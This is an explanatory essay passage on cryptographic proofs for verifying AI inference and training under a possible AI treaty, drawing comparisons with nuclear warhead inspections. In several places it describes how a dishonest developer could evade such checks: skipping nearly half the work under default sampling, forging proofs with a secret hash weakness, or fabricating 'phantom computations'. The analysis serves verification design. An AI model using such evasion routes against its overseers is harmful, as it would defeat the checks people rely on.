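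Exact proofs can also require changing the model. AI chips round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. A chip that keeps about seven digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by proving the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranks a different next token first than the original does 13.7% of the time, and it scores 1.4 points lower on a common knowledge test. The host must serve the whole-number version to its users, or the proof won't cover the model they use.

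Song instead checks random pieces of the calculation that the chips really performed, and allows for rounding. The sample has to be large because a cheat can prepare proofs in private and discard the ones that would fail. If a fraction σ of the work is false and the proof samples k pieces, the chance that at least one of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. Catching a cheat that skips a tenth of the work takes 691 pieces. Song samples from three separate groups. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Unlike the provider, a warhead host can't practise in private against the inspector's choices, because it learns them only during the inspection.

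### Proving how a model was trained

A treaty on AI development would need proofs about training as well as inference, and proofs about training are much harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Existing systems prove single training steps, mostly in fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts a finished model. One system needed about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. Another took between 17 and 31 seconds per step in tests reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Both prove changes only to a small add-on to the model. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take nearly two days, which is practical for fine-tuning. Training a leading model from scratch takes many more steps,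 and each is far larger.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer re-run only randomly chosen steps and prove that the results match its earlier commitments. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly from making the chips work in a repeatable order. The estimate leaves out the cost of generating the proofs, and nobody has measured the overhead at that scale. The paper also lists 13 unsolved research and engineering problems.

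Liang and colleagues prove only the finished model's test results, not anything about the training run. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. This method could support a rule about test scores, but it would not help with a limit on computing because the proof doesn't cover how the host made the model.

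### If the cryptography fails

Computational proofs can be trusted only if the cryptography behind them is secure, and AI has become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used one of the company's models to find two attacks, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on an earlier attack against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher.

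Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions rather than on HAWK or AES, so these attacks do not break them. But a developer whose model found a weakness in a hash function could keep it secret. If that developer were the host in an inspection, it could forge proofs that an inspector with weaker models would accept, whereas a warhead does not help its host deceive an inspector in this way.

An inspector can keep a proof for decades, and if its secrecy depends on a problem being hard to solve, a later discovery could expose the model's weights. By then the model would probably be obsolete, whereas a warhead design can stay sensitive for much longer. The bubble counts in the Princeton protocol don't carry this risk of later exposure, because a correct measurement contains no information about the design.

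*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A modest speed-up is harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. The same caution applies to FlashProve, because Anthropic proved the protocol in the proof-checking language Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out.

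Green is fairly hopeful about the longer run, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that AI has arrived at a good time because the world is choosing new cryptographic standards, and schemes that survive AI's attacks will deserve more confidence. An AI treaty could guard against a break in one hash function by using two unrelated ones, as the Warhead Passport does, and by letting the parties replace either one quickly.

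### Problems that both fields share

A cryptographic proof improves on an information barrier because the inspector doesn't have to trust the chip that produced it. But to learn what else the host's chips are doing, she needs sensors or devices that record data traffic. Baker and colleagues warn that security features built into AI chips are vulnerable to untrusted suppliers. Current protected computing modes also offer little defence against a skilled attacker with physical access, according to FAR.AI's report. The parties would again have to decide who examines the equipment last.

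A proof can also be valid even though the computation did not happen as claimed. Song's proofs show that the provider holds a consistent record of a calculation, but not which chips performed it. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry about "phantom computations", in which a developer invents a full set of consistent commitments, much as a warhead's owner could write a perfect service history for an empty container. They propose putting a recording device owned by the auditor on the cables between the machines, so that the developer has to match its commitments to traffic it did not record itself. The device would not capture data moving between chips inside one machine.

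Undeclared AI activity is at least as hard to find as undeclared warhead activity. Baker describes how early IAEA inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and how Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, so that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do the work of a large data centre. They think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden buildings.

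Finally, an honest host can fail a test. When a provider serves an ordinary model but proves a whole-number version, the two sometimes disagree, and the provider then cannot produce a proof. Song points out that these failures depend on values inside the model, so their pattern gradually reveals information about those values. Similarly, in the Princeton protocol, a count that isn't flat can expose part of the preload.

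Song's target is at most one honest failure in about a million replies. A service that gives a billion replies a day could still have around 950 failures daily. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. That rule is reasonable when a host turns inspectors away at the gate, but applying it to every missing proof could mean accusing an honest host hundreds of times a day. The parties would have to agree on how many unexplained failures to tolerate, and a dishonest host could hide a similar number of false replies among them.
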